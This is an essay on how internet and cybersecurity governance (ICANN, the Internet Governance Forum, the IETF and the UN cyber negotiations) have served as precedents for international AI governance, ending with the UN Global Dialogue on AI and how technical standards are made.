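# Internet and Cybersecurity Governance Research as a Precedent for AI Governance

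## What internet and cyber governance are, and why AI researchers looked to them

Internet governance means the rules, standards and procedures, public and private, that shape how the internet develops and how people use it. Cyber governance is broader and also covers state hacking, cybercrime and network security. In *The Regime Complex for Managing Global Cyber Activities*, the political scientist Joseph Nye (2014) takes his definition of internet governance from a 2005 UN working group, which named governments, companies and civil society as joint rule-makers. No single entity runs the internet, according to ICANN's *Help Us Shape The Internet's Future*. ICANN, a non-profit corporation, coordinates only domain names and top-level numeric addresses.

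### The layers of the internet

Writers on the subject usually divide the internet into layers, and *Three layers of the internet* (2024), from the Australian Department of Infrastructure, describes three. The infrastructure layer consists of cables, satellites, telephone towers and exchange points. Governments or companies own these, and each country regulates them in its own way. The logical layer above it consists of the numeric addresses that identify devices, the Domain Name System that matches names to those addresses, and the protocols, or shared technical rules, that machines use to exchange data. International bodies such as ICANN and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a group of engineers, set the rules for this layer. The content layer, at the top, consists of websites, platforms and applications, and the policies that apply to them depend on where they operate. The department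 places the governance of AI applications in the content layer.

A person who opens a foreign news site uses all three. The request travels over someone's cable, the domain name system finds the right machine, and the article may be legal in one country but not the other.

The layers matter because power works differently in each. Nye observes that physical infrastructure is scarce, costs more as it grows and sits within a state's territory, so governments can exercise their usual jurisdiction over it. Information gets cheaper to supply at scale and crosses borders easily, which makes jurisdiction harder to exercise. Each layer can also be used to affect the other. An attacker can use a cheap informational attack against expensive physical equipment, and a government that controls the equipment gains some control over the information passing through it. The legal scholar Yochai Benkler (2000)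 had already used the three layers in *From Consumers to Users* to identify where political choices were being made. Lawmakers were deciding separately on access to cable networks, legal locks on software and ownership of content. At each layer, the decision affected whether the public would make and exchange information or only choose from what firms sold.

### Technical functions and the conduct of states

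Keeping the internet working and keeping states from attacking each other through it are separate problems, and the first has been handled far more successfully. IETF engineers settle standards by "rough consensus and running code" rather than by voting, and companies then decide which standards to build into their products. Nearly every government gains from being connected. As of 2014, Nye wrote, no state had found that it would benefit from abandoning the shared system of names and standards.

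Governments have no such common interest in restricting state hacking. When Nye wrote, more than 30 governments were reputed to be developing offensive capabilities, and espionage was easy and relatively safe. The use of cyber weapons had become a practical matter for governments after the Stuxnet virus disrupted Iran's nuclear centrifuges in 2009 and 2010. A rule against such operations requires its signatories to give up something they want, unlike a rule about address formats.

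The two sides also have different decision-makers. The technical side is largely multistakeholder, with companies, engineers, civil society and governments deciding or discussing matters together. The security side is mostly multilateral, with governments negotiating with each other. In the UN's new permanent forum on cyber security, the Global Mechanism, companies, academics and non-governmental organisations may attend and speak once accredited, but a single state's objection can hold up accreditation, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, says that only member states may negotiate and make decisions. Hisham Ibrahim, in *Why Effective Digital Governance Begins with Understanding the Internet Itself*, divides the field into three jobs (technical coordination, internet governance and the governance of digital technology generally) and warns that confusing them could damage all three. Nye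 calls the whole field a regime complex, a loosely linked set of overlapping institutions with none in charge of the rest.

### "Cyber security" and "information security"

Governments do not agree on what they are trying to secure. Western governments use "cyber security" to mean protecting networks, machines and data from intrusion and damage, while Russia and China use "information security", which also includes control of content. According to Nye, authoritarian governments regard information that crosses their borders and endangers their stability as a threat in itself, however it arrives. Russia and China have proposed UN resolutions to that effect. Such governments would like other states to help filter this information, but democracies often cannot. Nye gives the example of an email to China from Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned there, which the United States could not block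 without violating the free speech clauses of its own constitution.

The contrast is less clear in practice. Democracies also control some content, above all child pornography, and they differ among themselves over hate speech. The best-known clash between the camps didn't divide neatly into free and unfree countries either. At a 2012 conference in Dubai of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency, states voted 89 to 55 against the Western position. The underlying dispute was over the agency's role in governing the internet. Nye points out that some of the 89 were post-colonial or developing countries worried about sovereignty or their own telecoms companies.

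Both vocabularies are still in use. The Global Mechanism held its first substantive session in July 2026. The Russian association NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) described it as a meeting on "international information security" at which Russia pressed for legally binding agreements. *EU promotes global cooperation on cybersecurity at first UN Global Mechanism session* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), described the same five days as work on cybersecurity and responsible state behaviour. The forum's official title uses neither term, referring instead to "developments in the field of ICTs" (information and communications technologies). The choice of term matters for AI because, if AI applications belong to the content layer, an agreement on information security could cover what a chatbot tells its users, while one on cybersecurity would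 more naturally cover only the safety of the systems it runs on.

### From 1998 to 2026

ICANN began work in 1998. At a UN summit held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, participants argued over who should govern the internet. The summit ended with the launch of the Internet Governance Forum. *Fragment or not fragment* (CircleID, 2023) recounts that the forum was meant for discussion, not for negotiation between governments. The Dubai vote followed in 2012. Six UN Groups of Governmental Experts (GGEs), which were small negotiating groups, worked on cybersecurity between 2004 and 2021. From 2019 the UN also ran an Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG), in which every member state could take part. States adopted its final report by consensus on 11 July 2025 and agreed to set up the Global Mechanism, which Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, calls the first permanent UN mechanism on the subject.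 The Global Mechanism scheduled an organisational session for 30 and 31 March 2026, held its first substantive plenary from 20 to 24 July, and set its first thematic group meetings for 7 to 11 December.

### AI governance becomes a field

AI governance became a distinct research field in about 2017 and 2018, though the date is partly a convention, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had discussed some of the same questions in 2014. The political scientist Allan Dafoe wrote the first draft of a research agenda in July 2017 and released version 1.0 in August 2018. Around the same time, a group at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute took the name Centre for the Governance of AI. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, Dafoe said the group had almost a dozen people. The group's annual report, GovAI (2018), described the field as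 "in its infancy".

AI governance was a young field with almost no cases of its own. Its researchers cared most about AI far more capable than the systems of 2018. Because that technology did not exist yet, they could not study how governments had handled it, but they could study how governments had handled other things. In the abstract for the CISAC talk *Governing the AI Revolution*, Dafoe wrote that the work had to draw on all of social science and policy expertise.

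The agenda itself, Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, is full of comparisons, mostly in the form of questions. To understand a possible race between countries to build advanced AI, Dafoe proposes looking at the nuclear arms race, other arms races and patent races, and then at slower changes such as industrialisation, electrification and computerisation. The next question is in what ways each of these fails as an analogy. For international control Dafoe sketches four models of rising strength:

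- an agency that sets safety standards;
- a body like the World Trade Organization or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which also checks compliance and authorises sanctions;
- an institution with the means to enforce cooperation itself;
- an authority that holds a monopoly on the dangerous technology, as American planners proposed for atomic energy in 1946.

The nuclear comparison appears throughout Dafoe's main text, but cyber governance appears in only one footnote. Dafoe expects international cooperation often to begin with norms (shared expectations about proper behaviour), then to move through weak treaties and settle into institutions. The footnote, attached to the passage on norms, cites an article by Nye in favour of norms for cyberspace and a piece by Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan on why no cyber arms control agreements exist. Dafoe adds that cyber weapons may be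 an example of a technology with limited potential for arms control. This is direct evidence that cyber governance research reached the new field at its start, bringing both a hopeful lesson and a discouraging one.

### Three uses of a precedent

Researchers can use a precedent as an institution to copy, a concept to borrow or a failure to avoid, and each use needs a different kind of support. Copying an institution requires that the two technologies share the features that made the institution work. A borrowed concept only needs to describe the new situation well. Researchers can learn from a failure even where the technologies differ, if they know why the original effort failed and whether that cause is present again.

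The nuclear comparison is the dominant one in writing on AI and international security, and it has been used in all three ways. Hatz (2025) reviewed this work systematically in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language work that paired nuclear terms with artificial intelligence, then checked the reference lists. The review included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and explicitly drew on the nuclear domain. It excluded those that made no recommendation or mentioned the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory. Hatz sorted the remaining 43 works by the problem they addressed: the early years of a transformative technology, international security strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation.

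The IAEA is the obvious institution to copy, but most of the analyses that discuss an "IAEA for AI" also stress the idea's limits. Inspectors can count and measure nuclear material, whereas software is diffuse and changes fast. Private companies lead its development, and there is no consensus on its dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima. Hatz's example of a borrowed concept is "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted from the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. In their version, each power's ability to attack the other's AI infrastructure deters both from seeking dominance. The failure to avoid is the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American superiority permanent, and the lesson drawn for AI is that rivals will not accept a scheme that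 locks in one country's lead.

Hatz's main finding is that the differences critics list between AI and nuclear weapons mostly weaken the first use. The other two uses still hold, and the differences may even help with avoiding failures, because learning that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself a result. Hatz adds that remembering the radical proposals of the 1940s makes radical proposals for AI easier to discuss, a function that does not fit neatly into any of the three uses.

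This conclusion may partly reflect the method, since a review that includes only works that engage with the nuclear case and then make recommendations will tend to find the case useful. It can show how researchers have used the comparison, but not whether the lessons are right. Hatz also notes that earlier studies focused on the 1940s, and more recent ones on the IAEA, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and arms control treaties. The most relevant analogy may change faster than researchers can finish studying it.

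### Four technologies compared

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study from the American research organisation RAND, compares the internet with nuclear technology, encryption products and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose these four mainly because influential people were already proposing to apply parts of their governance to AI. Vermeer identifies seven ways in which the four vary and scores the technologies on four characteristics.

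| Technology | Poses risks to safety or security | Dual use (civil and military) | Hard for newcomers to develop | Has physical assets that someone can control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | No | Yes | Less so over time | Yes |
| Encryption products | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The scores are one analyst's judgement, and some depend on the period being assessed. Genetic engineering gets a "no" for dual use because Vermeer describes it as it stood in 1975. That year, about 140 scientists, lawyers, journalists and officials met at Asilomar in California to agree on conditions for resuming experiments that researchers had voluntarily halted.

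The first of three themes in these histories is that governance lasts only as long as agreement on norms does. Vermeer illustrates this with encryption. In the 1970s the US National Security Agency tried to stop public funding of cryptography research and warned a professional society that a symposium would break arms export rules. In 1979 it instead talked to academics and won broad consent to a limited security review. Over the next two decades commerce came to depend on encryption, but the government kept treating strong products as munitions, and the consent broke down. Most of the export restrictions ended within a few years of a critical report by the National Academies in 1996. By then American firms had probably lost sales abroad, determined users had obtained strong encryption anyway, and standards contained deliberately weak "export-grade" options that were still causing security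 flaws in 2023.

The same story illustrates the second theme, that physical things are much easier to govern than knowledge or software, so nuclear non-proliferation concentrated on fissile material, weapons tests and delivery systems. Vermeer therefore advises caution about any AI policy that depends on controlling the spread of model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained system.

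The third theme is partnership between the public and private sectors, and the internet is the best example. The US Defense Department paid for the early research. Engineers developed the protocols in the open, through circulated memos called Requests for Comments, and in 1995 the government handed the main network to private operators. This arrangement limited the government's control over the technology it had funded. The IETF later refused an American request to change protocols to make lawful interception easier.

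Vermeer then matches governance models to kinds of AI. If AI is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on physical assets that can be monitored, nuclear governance is the closest model. If it is dangerous but cheap to build, genetic engineering is the better model and encryption is a cautionary example. The internet model suits AI that poses minimal risks. In that case, governments would fund promising work that lacks commercial backing, protect the public on matters such as privacy and bias, and leave the rest to private bodies that can agree on standards by consensus.

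Vermeer lists two ways in which AI resembles the internet. The end products are not physical, and the work has been mainly civilian and privately led. Some advocates of open AI development also appeal to similar values. Vermeer cites a 2023 statement on openness by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, but notes that it does not mention the internet, so the similarity is not evidence of borrowing. Vermeer considers risk the decisive difference, because nobody saw overt dangers to human safety or national security when the internet began, whereas people have associated AI with them from the start. Anyone who proposes the internet model for AI at large would have to explain how it would handle those dangers and competition between hostile states.

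That is a fair objection to the model Vermeer describes, the early, technical internet of engineers and open standards. The internet's "no" in the risk column fits that period but fits poorly with what came after Stuxnet. The four cases don't include the wider field of cyber governance, such as UN negotiations over state hacking and disputes about who attacked whom, although it deals with serious risks, rival powers and mostly intangible weapons. Vermeer's comparison therefore counts against having a body like the IETF govern dangerous AI, but leaves open what AI governance could learn from attempts to restrain states in cyberspace.

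## Multistakeholder governance: ICANN, the Internet Governance Forum and their AI counterparts

The internet model that Vermeer keeps for low-risk AI includes two different kinds of institution, both called "multistakeholder". ICANN makes decisions that bind companies worldwide, while the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) makes no binding decisions. A proposal for multistakeholder governance of AI could therefore mean either a new authority or an annual conference, and these need very different conditions to work.

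Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech who took part in ICANN's early disputes, blames the word "multistakeholder" for much of the confusion. In a 2024 keynote speech published by the Internet Governance Project (2024), a policy group he runs, he pointed out that ICANN's founders never used the word and spoke instead of "privatization". The term seems to have come from UN summits in the 1990s, and internet organisations took it up between 2002 and 2005, when they had to justify themselves to governments. Mueller argues that any body can call itself multistakeholder by inviting enough people, and that the label obscures who makes the decisions.

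### How ICANN decides

The domain name system finds the machine behind a name such as example.org by reading the name from right to left. A root server points to the servers for .org, those servers point to the ones for example.org, and these return the numeric address. The root servers use a file called the root zone, which lists every top-level domain, such as .org or .fr, and the servers responsible for it. Ordinary users can't reach names under a top-level domain that is missing from this file.

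ICANN's authority comes from its role in deciding what goes into that file, and it exercises it through private contracts. An organisation that runs a generic domain such as .org, known as a registry, signs a contract with ICANN. The firms that sell names in these domains to the public, known as registrars, need ICANN's accreditation. A registrar in Japan follows the rules of a Californian non-profit because it otherwise couldn't sell those names, not because a treaty obliges it to. Operators of country domains such as .fr have much more freedom.

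Working groups of registries, registrars, other businesses, civil society organisations and individual users draft the policies behind many of the rules in ICANN's contracts, put them out for comment and send them to ICANN's board. Governments can lobby hard through an advisory committee but have no vote on the board, a position that Mueller calls "uniquely non-supreme". ICANN's bylaws also forbid it to regulate content, so its authority is narrow.

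Mueller explains that everyone keeps to one root because the arrangement is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing course alone. If 100 networks share a root and each gains one unit of value from every other network it can reach by name, each has 99 units. A network that moves alone to an incompatible root has none, and ten that move together have nine each. A government that dislikes ICANN therefore still has a reason to stay, unless it can get most of the world to move too.

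In CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*, Charles Mok, a research scholar at Stanford and a trustee of the Internet Society, writes that the uniqueness of domain names also helps fund ICANN. Because only one person can hold a given name, registries and registrars can charge for it, and ICANN gets a recurring income from these charges. ICANN spends part of this money on helping people take part in its work.

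### A summit that ended in a forum

Governments challenged this arrangement at the UN's World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), held in 2003 and 2005. They objected that a private body was making public policy and that the US government supervised it. The engineers thought the internet had succeeded because governments had left it alone, and they distrusted the motives of states such as China, Saudi Arabia and Russia. Mueller, who gives this account, sympathises with the engineers but concedes that American control was a large departure from the model they were defending.

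In 2005 the UN's Working Group on Internet Governance said that no single government should have a pre-eminent role. It also proposed a new forum with a very light structure, which should not duplicate existing institutions. Mueller reads the definition of internet governance that came out of the World Summit on the Information Society as giving each kind of participant a separate role and reserving public policy for states. He thinks the internet community was wrong to welcome it, because ICANN was already making public policy on names and addresses and the friendly wording helped everyone avoid acknowledging this.

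CircleID's *From Tunis New Internet Governance Forum* described the bargain that ended the summit, in which the United States and ICANN kept control of the domain name system for the time being and the argument about it moved to the UN. In the WSIS's *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005), governments asked the UN Secretary-General to convene the Internet Governance Forum by the second quarter of 2006. Its mandate, reproduced in IP Justice's *The Mandate of the IGF*, was to discuss public policy, help other bodies communicate with each other and address subjects that no existing body covered. CircleID reported that Paragraph 77 of the agenda barred the forum from exercising oversight, producing binding results or taking part in the daily running of the internet.

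A participant in the negotiations over the Internet Governance Forum told APC, a network of civil society groups, that the United States, business and the Internet Society had opposed the forum "from Day One" and that civil society had got it approved. This is one side's account, but if it is right, American officials first resisted the best-known forum of the multistakeholder model they later championed.

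### Dubai and the end of American oversight

The United States never meant to supervise ICANN for long. In its 1997 Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, the Clinton administration rejected both national regulation and intergovernmental control in favour of private contracts. A White Paper the following year set 30 September 2000 as the date for the government to withdraw, but it did not do so until October 2016.

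ICANN's own disorder accounts for much of the delay in ending US oversight, because few people trusted it to run itself. Mueller recounts the history to Hendrix (2025) in *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us About the Future*. Jon Postel, the computer scientist whose legacy ICANN was built to continue, assembled the first board somewhat secretly and arbitrarily. The US Department of Commerce approved the new body on condition that it create a membership with some role in electing the board. ICANN put this off for three years and cut the number of elected seats. Voters then chose critics such as Karl Auerbach and Andy Müller-Maguhn, a member of the hackers' association Chaos Computer Club. The rest of the board shut the newcomers out of decisions, and ICANN later abolished elections. In 2002 ICANN's own president called the experiment a failure and asked governments to rescue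 it.

American supervision of ICANN became harder to defend at the 2012 Dubai conference, where states met to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a treaty of the UN's telecoms agency. Eighty-nine states signed the new text and 55 did not, the split that Nye reports. According to Mueller, other governments kept pointing out that the American delegates opposed state control of the internet while their own government supervised ICANN. In June 2013 Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance. US control of ICANN played no part in the surveillance, but the two became linked politically. Early in 2014 the Department of Commerce announced that it would give up its supervisory role. On this account, Dubai helped bring about the multistakeholder side's greatest success, even though the conference looks like a defeat for that side.

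That April, Brazil hosted a conference called NETmundial, where speakers from government, business and civil society stood in separate lines and took turns. Mueller calls it the peak of the movement. The handover still took two years, because the US government required ICANN to reform its accountability first, which meant overhauling its bylaws. In Congress, Senator Ted Cruz argued that the plan would hand the internet to Russia and China and lead to censorship.

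ICANN has since refused to remove Russian domain names over the invasion of Ukraine. Georgia Tech's *How a Decades-Old Tech Battle Remains as Relevant Today as Ever* reports that Mueller cites this as evidence of ICANN's neutrality. The refusal shows that ICANN can resist pressure from Russia's opponents, which isn't quite the danger Cruz described. Mueller also lists ICANN's failings, including slow policymaking and the attempted sale of the .org registry.

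### The twenty-year review

The IGF operated under temporary mandates, which the UN renewed in 2010 and 2015. On 17 December 2025, the General Assembly concluded its review of the results of the World Summit on the Information Society and adopted an outcome document by consensus. CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document* reports that the document made the IGF a permanent UN forum.

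The old disagreement returned in a milder form. According to Global Partners Digital (2025), members of the G77, the main group of developing countries, complained that governments and companies in richer countries were making decisions that affected them. Late in the talks, negotiators argued over whether the IGF should have a segment for governments. They agreed on a governmental dialogue in which all stakeholders take part, and left the details for later. Afnic, which runs the .fr domain, notes that the forum still has no formal decision-making power and that making it permanent does not determine how it will work.

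Supporters of multistakeholder and multilateral governance could both claim the result. *Developments in the internet governance environment October to December 2025*, by DENIC, the operator of .de, found that the review had strengthened the multistakeholder model, though the text was very cautious on disputes such as cybercrime and digital taxation. RCC, a telecoms body of post-Soviet states, summarised the same document as favouring a "multilateral approach", though translation may explain part of the difference.

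### Does AI have a root?

Mueller finds it laughable that the UN, think tanks and companies call for global governance of AI, because they have nothing that would give them leverage over developers. AI has no equivalent of the domain name system's root zone, and its developers don't share an interest in keeping one consistent system. Domain names were also new, and only one government had authority over them when ICANN began. A global AI body would have to take power from states that already hold it or want it.

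The best candidate for a root in AI is computing power, which depends on advanced chips. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports a finding by the UN's scientific panel on AI that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. But although computing power is concentrated, it is not unique like the root. A country that loses access to chips has every reason to make its own, whereas it would gain little by building a second root. Mueller observes that American efforts to exclude China encourage Chinese self-reliance.

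Models are a weaker candidate because users can switch between them and anyone can copy an open one, as Mueller says of China's DeepSeek. A registry for AI agents might one day need unique identifiers, as the domain name system does, but it would govern how agents find each other, not what they can do.

Mok reaches the same conclusion by considering what people want. The internet's pioneers aspired to "one world, one Internet", but he doubts that any sane person wants one AI. Most governments want more competitors, and they see AI sovereignty as a way to protect their autonomy and languages. Komaitis (2026) similarly argues in *The Internet Had a North Star* that democracies and autocracies all wanted networks to connect, even as they fought over censorship and surveillance, but they do not agree on whether to speed AI up, restrain it or spread it more widely.

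These arguments count against copying ICANN's power to enforce, but they leave room for borrowing smaller features, such as giving governments an advisory role or letting outsiders challenge a decision. Digital Watch's *WS #187 Bridging Internet AI Governance From Theory to Practice* records an IGF workshop at which Renata Mielli of Brazil's internet steering committee thought that freedom and interoperability could carry over to AI, but that net neutrality might not, because AI systems are never neutral.

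### Mueller's case against "AI governance"

Mueller also doubts that AI is a separate thing to govern. His 2025 article *It's Just Distributed Computing* presents this argument, and *Why Regulating AI Misses the Point*, an episode of the podcast AI lab TL;DR, summarizes it. He argues that what people call AI is software that runs on networked computers and large stores of data. When someone says AI is causing a problem, he suggests replacing "AI" with "computing" and checking whether the sentence makes as much sense. If it does, he thinks the remedy should address the particular use. For facial recognition, he would regulate what the police do. He also rejects the idea that regulators can prevent all of a technology's harms in advance.

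The argument works well for facial recognition, where the harm depends on who uses the software and for what, but less well for a general-purpose model. The developer decides how to train the model and what safeguards to add. Those decisions affect every later use, and rules for the police don't cover them. The US government already treats some models as a distinct object. Tanner and colleagues describe a June 2026 executive order that sets up a process for designating "covered frontier models" and a voluntary scheme for giving officials access before release. The UN panel also warns in its report that it may be too late to act by the time evidence of harm is clear, which bears on Mueller's last point.

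Mueller is less dismissive in the conclusion of his 2025 book on ICANN, where he suggests that multistakeholder principles, industry self-regulation or new transnational arrangements might handle AI better than state control alone. But he told Hendrix that nation-states, agreements between them and private institutions all looked unable to handle it, and that he did not know where things were going.

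### Mok, Bekele and the value of winning

In early 2026 Mok's article set off a dispute about ICANN's record. He was replying to Chris McElroy, who had asked readers of CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance* what the two fields could learn from each other. Some of McElroy's questions assumed that civil society had been decorative at ICANN and that ICANN's accountability was "performative". Mok granted that the accountability was flawed but disagreed that it was performative. He thought AI governance lacked bottom-up decision-making and power sharing and wanted it to take both from ICANN, though he did not offer ICANN as a model. In his view, the AI summits had become roadshows where hosts looked for investment deals.

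Sophia Bekele, whose organisation had applied to run the .africa domain, answered Mok on 6 March in *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory* (Bekele, 2026). She wrote that he was holding up ICANN as a potential model for AI. Mok replied the next day that she had misread him and that his answer had been "no".

Her evidence still deserves attention. It comes from the Independent Review Process, in which a panel judges whether ICANN has broken its own bylaws. Bekele's side won its case over .africa and then went to court. It lost there because its lawyers had told the panel that they had no other forum, and judicial estoppel stops a party from contradicting its earlier position. Bekele alleges that documents in the case revealed misconduct by ICANN staff, but they were never tested at trial. Another applicant won its review and $235,000 in fees, yet ICANN still denied it .inc, .llc and .llp.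 The registrar Namecheap won on transparency, but the contracts it had challenged did not change. The .persiangulf case lasted eleven years and ended in January 2026, after it emerged that the claimant company had ceased to exist in 2018.

Bekele is a party to one of these disputes and chose the others, so her cases can't show how often the process fails. The .africa and .persiangulf cases also began before the 2016 reforms. But she puts the cost of filing at millions of dollars, which must keep many people with good complaints away. Mueller, who is far friendlier to ICANN, agrees that for years it offered endless working groups and comment periods instead of accountability. The cases suggest that a right to complain about a future AI body's decisions would do little good unless the reviewers could change them.

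Mok conceded that he might accept the word "decorative" on his most cynical days, but he argued that ICANN had at least included civil society from the beginning.

### The UN's Global Dialogue on AI

On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel, an arrangement much closer to the IGF than to ICANN.

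| | Internet Governance Forum | Global Dialogue on AI Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Discuss internet policy | Discuss cooperation on AI and share practices |
| Excluded | Daily technical operations | Military AI |
| Participants | Governments, business, civil society, engineers | The same, with a high-level segment for governments |
| Output | Non-binding discussion | A summary by two co-chairs; in 2027, also "common understandings" between governments |
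| Duration | Permanent since December 2025 | Sessions set for 2026 and 2027; continuation undecided |

The resolution doesn't mention the IGF, so the resemblance doesn't prove copying. Governments did, however, recognise the IGF and agree to start the Dialogue in the same document, the Global Digital Compact of 2024. Internet specialists had also been urging the comparison since before the first AI safety summit in 2023, as in Tech Policy Press' *Why Internet Governance Must Inform AI Governance*. Mok doubts that people in AI governance were listening, and writes that many of them have never heard of ICANN. A clearer case of borrowing is the AI for Good Global Commission, a group of political leaders and company executives that first met in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues report that it builds on the model of the UN's earlier Broadband Commission.

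The scientific panel has no counterpart in the IGF's founding mandate. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity and write an annual report that must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. The General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* quotes the American delegate calling the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The United States had already resisted a larger UN role in the internet in Dubai, but this time it was objecting to a body that can only summarise research.

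The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. More than 1,500 written submissions preceded it. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The United States sent a White House adviser, and some leading AI developers stayed away. The developers' absence matters more than it would at a typical conference, because under the ICANN model the companies bound by the rules take part in the working groups.

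Komaitis thought the UN had confused consultation with collaboration. Governments sat at the centre, while companies, open-source developers and civil society attended as guests. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs' summary reported convergence on AI's promise for development, the divide between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need to cooperate. The national statements show less agreement. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) found no mention of human rights in the joint statement of the G77 and China, whereas the EU, Australia and Uruguay all referred to them. Access to the technology was the only theme that recurred throughout.

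### The case for a forum that only talks

Just before the Geneva meeting, Pielemeier, Hickok and Kakkar (2026), in *As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, defended the WSIS process as a guide for AI. Two of them work for the Global Network Initiative, which brings companies and civil society together on human rights. They credit WSIS with letting in an unprecedented range of participants and with tying digital policy to development, which gave poorer countries a reason to engage. They also praise it for not seeking a global treaty or trying to bring standard-setting under the UN. They advise building on the IGF's network of national and regional meetings instead of starting afresh. They admit that critics have long faulted WSIS for producing few tangible results, and they want the Dialogue to seek commitments and track them.

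Their argument is strongest on participation. Wealthy governments and technology companies were overrepresented at the early AI summits, which were small, while the IGF has twenty years of experience with broader participation. Their case for avoiding decisions is weaker. The IGF could limit itself to discussion because ICANN and the engineering standards bodies were already keeping the internet running. AI has national laws and a growing number of standards, but no global body coordinates it as ICANN coordinates domain names, so a forum modelled on the IGF could rely much less on other institutions to make decisions.

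The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will go beyond the IGF's original design. Its co-chairs, diplomats from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold consultations between governments to agree on priorities for international AI governance. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) notes that the universal membership that gives the Dialogue its legitimacy also makes agreement harder. In CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, civil society groups have asked the co-chairs to consult more widely by attending the IGF. The General Assembly may then decide whether the Dialogue continues when it reviews the Global Digital Compact at its eighty-second session.

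## Technical standards written by companies and engineers

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the rules that let networks connect. Because the IETF and other engineering bodies did this kind of work, the Internet Governance Forum could limit itself to discussion. Companies follow IETF standards even though the IETF has no treaty behind it and no power to make anyone comply. This success depended on an incentive that safety work often lacks, so it may not carry over to standards that AI developers write for themselves.

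### How the IETF makes a standard

Work usually begins with an Internet-Draft, which anyone may submit and which expires after about six months unless renewed. A working group, open to anyone who joins its mailing list, debates and revises the draft. Participants can then raise final objections during a "last call", and a steering group decides whether to publish the text as a numbered Request for Comments (RFC).

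*On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) is the best guide to how people argue in the IETF, and it went through most of these stages itself. It explains what the IETF means by "rough consensus", although it is only informational and no working group produced it. Resnick's 2013 draft was dated 18 March and set to expire six months later. The steering group invited comments until 4 November (IESG, *Last Call*, 2013) and announced its approval the following April (IESG, *Document Action*, 2014).

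The IETF has no members, so it has no way to define who could vote. Instead, the chair of a working group asks what objections people have and whether the group has dealt with them. At meetings the chair sometimes asks each side to hum, to get a sense of where to start the discussion without counting votes. Resnick gives two examples of how this differs from majority rule. In one, a hundred people support a protocol and a few object that it will congest the network. If nobody has answered the objection, there is no consensus. In the other, five experts prefer a well-tested algorithm, and a sixth, who has lost the argument, gets a hundred people to write in for a different one. If they can give no reasons when the chair asks, the chair may declare rough consensus despite their opposition. Anyone who thinks the chair is wrong can appeal.

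The other half of the IETF's motto, "running code", means that working software counts for more than a design on paper. The motto comes from a 1992 talk by David Clark, given when the internet's protocols were competing with OSI, a more elaborate set of network standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). In his slides, reproduced in BMann Consulting's *Rough Consensus And Running Code*, Clark called OSI "the standards elephant of yesterday" and warned the IETF that it had become the elephant of today. He also described a lasting tension between an open process in which everyone is heard and a closed one that makes progress, and between moving quickly enough to keep up with reality and slowly enough to think.

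Companies don't always adopt a standard after it is published. In the 1990s, the IETF published IPv6, a new internet addressing system with room for far more devices. Two decades later, many networks still relied on its predecessor because the two systems could not communicate directly and networks that switched early gained little.

### Standards made by states

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is an organisation of governments, though companies can join its technical work. It coordinates the use of radio frequencies and writes telecoms standards called Recommendations, which are generally not binding until a country puts them into law. According to Nye, authoritarian governments and those of many developing countries thought the ITU's bloc politics would serve them better than the internet's existing arrangements, while Western governments feared that the ITU's cumbersome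 procedures would destroy the flexibility of those arrangements.

A small country has the same vote as the United States in the ITU, but it has no vote in the IETF, where its influence depends on whether it can send engineers who know the subject and have the time to follow it for years. The IETF is open to everyone, but people whose employers pay them to attend benefit most from that openness.

### The politics inside a protocol

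It matters who writes technical standards because they are also political. The internet governance scholar Laura DeNardis made this argument in her 2009 book *Protocol Politics*, which used IPv6 as its main case. One early method of forming an IPv6 address included a permanent number from the device's hardware, so a website could have recognised the same laptop wherever it connected. The engineers later added a way to use temporary, random addresses. They had made a decision about privacy while settling the format of an address, and few people outside the IETF could have known there was a decision to make. The IETF's refusal to make wiretapping easier was equally political.

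In DeNardis's later view, the right question was which form of governance would be most effective in each context. She did not conclude that governments should take over, and Nye quotes her as saying that asking whether the United Nations or some other organisation should control the internet "makes no sense whatsoever".

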